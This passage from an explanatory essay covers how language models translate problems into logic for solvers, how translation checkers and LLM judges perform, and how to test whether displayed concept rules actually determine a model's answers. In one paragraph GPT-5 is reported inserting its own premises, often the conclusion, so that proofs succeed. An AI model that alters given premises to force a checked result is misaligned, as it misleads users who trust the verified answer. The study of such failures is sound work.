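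Alternatively, the language model can translate a problem from English into logic and leave the deduction to a solver. This makes the deduction reliable, but the model may mistranslate the problem. For example, a common mistake in translating "every pedestrian is a person" is to write "and" where the formula needs "if … then", which changes the meaning to "everything is a pedestrian and a person". If Ann is a pedestrian and the solver is asked whether she is a person, it correctly answers yes with either formula. The mistake shows only when the question is about something that isn't a pedestrian, such as a lamp post, which the wrong formula implies is a person.

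*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) reports results for three small language models on three sets of logic puzzles. Between 66% and 74% of the translated sentences matched the reference translation, yet a solver using unchecked translations answered 85% to 99% of the questions correctly. One percentage can't simply be subtracted from the other, because the first counts sentences and the second counts questions that combine many sentences.

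Their experiments with a translation checker allow a closer estimate. The checker uses a hand-built English grammar to derive the possible readings of a sentence, and certifies a translation if a solver can prove it equivalent to one of them. For 70.2% of the 19,021 questions in the RuleTaker benchmark, every sentence had a certified translation, and all the answers to these questions were right. When the system also accepted uncertified translations where it had no certified one, it answered 92.8% of all questions correctly, and 96.1% of its answers were right. So about 26% of the questions got an answer that relied on at least one uncertified translation, and about 86% of those answers were right. On another benchmark, PrOntoQA, the corresponding share was practically 100%.

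The checker doesn't recognise synonyms, so it can fail to certify a correct translation. But on RuleTaker its verdicts agreed with the reference translations in 99.9% of cases, so most of the uncertified translations probably did contain a mistake. The answers can still be correct, partly because a question may not depend on the mistranslated sentence. The user, however, reads that sentence as part of the problem the solver worked on.

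Stronger models make subtler mistakes. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 reasoning problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and had them write formulas and proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. When the models wrote the formulas and proofs in a single pass, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. Kim and colleagues found no sign that the models systematically distorted the translation to make a proof succeed.

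Splitting the work into a translation stage and a proof stage made things worse. GPT-5 was supposed to keep the translated premises unchanged in the proof stage, but in 107 of 909 runs it added its own, most often the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages reveals these additions. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the premises, but it made mistakes in the translation, which this comparison can't detect. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as though it already stated the conclusion. The proof was valid and the answer was right, but the translation left out the step of establishing that the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo.

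A second language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed this case. Clark and Katz also found such judges unreliable. On long sentences, the best of their small models accepted 98.8% of the correct translations but rejected only 49.9% of those with a single planted error. Their grammar-based checker made no mistakes on the same sentences, but when they required a certificate for every sentence on ProofWriter, the third benchmark, only about a quarter of the questions could be answered.

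### Testing what decides the answer

The most direct test is to group the test inputs by their predicted concept values and look for groups that contain more than one answer. A single pair with the same concept values but different answers, like frames A and B, proves that the displayed concepts don't determine the answer. The test is a practical form of a condition in Barbiero and colleagues' later definition of interpretability, that the input should add no information about the answer once the concepts are known. Deep Concept Reasoner can fail this test even though it executes every rule it displays.

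With many concepts, hardly any two inputs agree on all of them. The developer can then keep one image's truth values and insert the embeddings, or the side-channel value, from another image with matching concepts. If the answer changes, the truth values weren't enough to determine it, though some of the resulting combinations may never occur in practice. If the answer never changes, the test shows that the truth values were enough only for the combinations tried.

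Debot and Marra remove the side channel, which requires no matching pairs. The result is easy to misread when one answer is much more common than the others. If the correct answer is "go" in 95% of frames, a model that always outputs "go" without its side channel will agree with the full model most of the time, so the developer should report agreement separately for "stop" and "go".

When a model displays rules next to a separate prediction, the developer can run the rules alone and count how often their answer matches the prediction on the same input. Comparing overall accuracy isn't enough, as the range of 3.9% to 65% for CLMN shows. When a model translates sentences into logic, the rules always agree with the solver, so the test has to compare the formulas with the original sentences.

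The hardest test is predicting new cases. People study a set of explanations, then get the concept values of new inputs and say what the model will do. With a single fixed rule, they only have to apply it. With a rulebook, a developer can work out in advance how many combinations of concepts have the same outcome under every rule, which is three out of four in the "go" rulebook above. With Deep Concept Reasoner, nobody can list the possible rules in advance, so only trials with new inputs can show how well people predict its output.

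### When one faithful rule is enough

Defenders of these models can reply that a rule the model executed is useful even if nobody knows why the network chose it. An embedding classifier doesn't provide such a rule. Barbiero and colleagues describe one prediction counted as wrong where the displayed rule was correct and the example had been mislabelled. In other wrong predictions, the rule showed that the encoder had predicted a concept incorrectly. They also found that small changes to an input hardly changed the explanation, so a rule probably applies to very similar cases too.

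This is enough for reviewing a single decision. If a model grades a knee x-ray as severe because of a bone spur and a narrow joint space, a radiologist can look for both and judge whether they justify the grade. The radiologist doesn't need to know which rule the model would apply to the next patient. This is also enough for a developer who is collecting suspicious rules to find bugs.

A rule that explains one decision isn't enough to tell people what to change. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan under the rule "refuse if the applicant has no steady job". The applicant finds a job and applies again, but the network now selects the rule "refuse if the applicant has no savings". Both explanations were true, but acting on the first didn't get the applicant a loan. Barbiero and colleagues generate counterexamples by switching a rule's concepts one at a time until the prediction changes. These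 have the same limitation, because a real change in the applicant's circumstances would also change the embeddings, and perhaps the rule too. A rule for one case also can't show that the bank treats like cases alike, since two applicants with identical concept values may get different rules.

A finite rulebook helps the applicant somewhat more, because they can ask for every rule and make sure that none leads to a refusal. A safety engineer can use the rulebook alone to certify that the car never drives on when "pedestrian" is active. To certify the same for red lights, with the two "go" rules above, the engineer would have to either delete the first rule or understand the selector.
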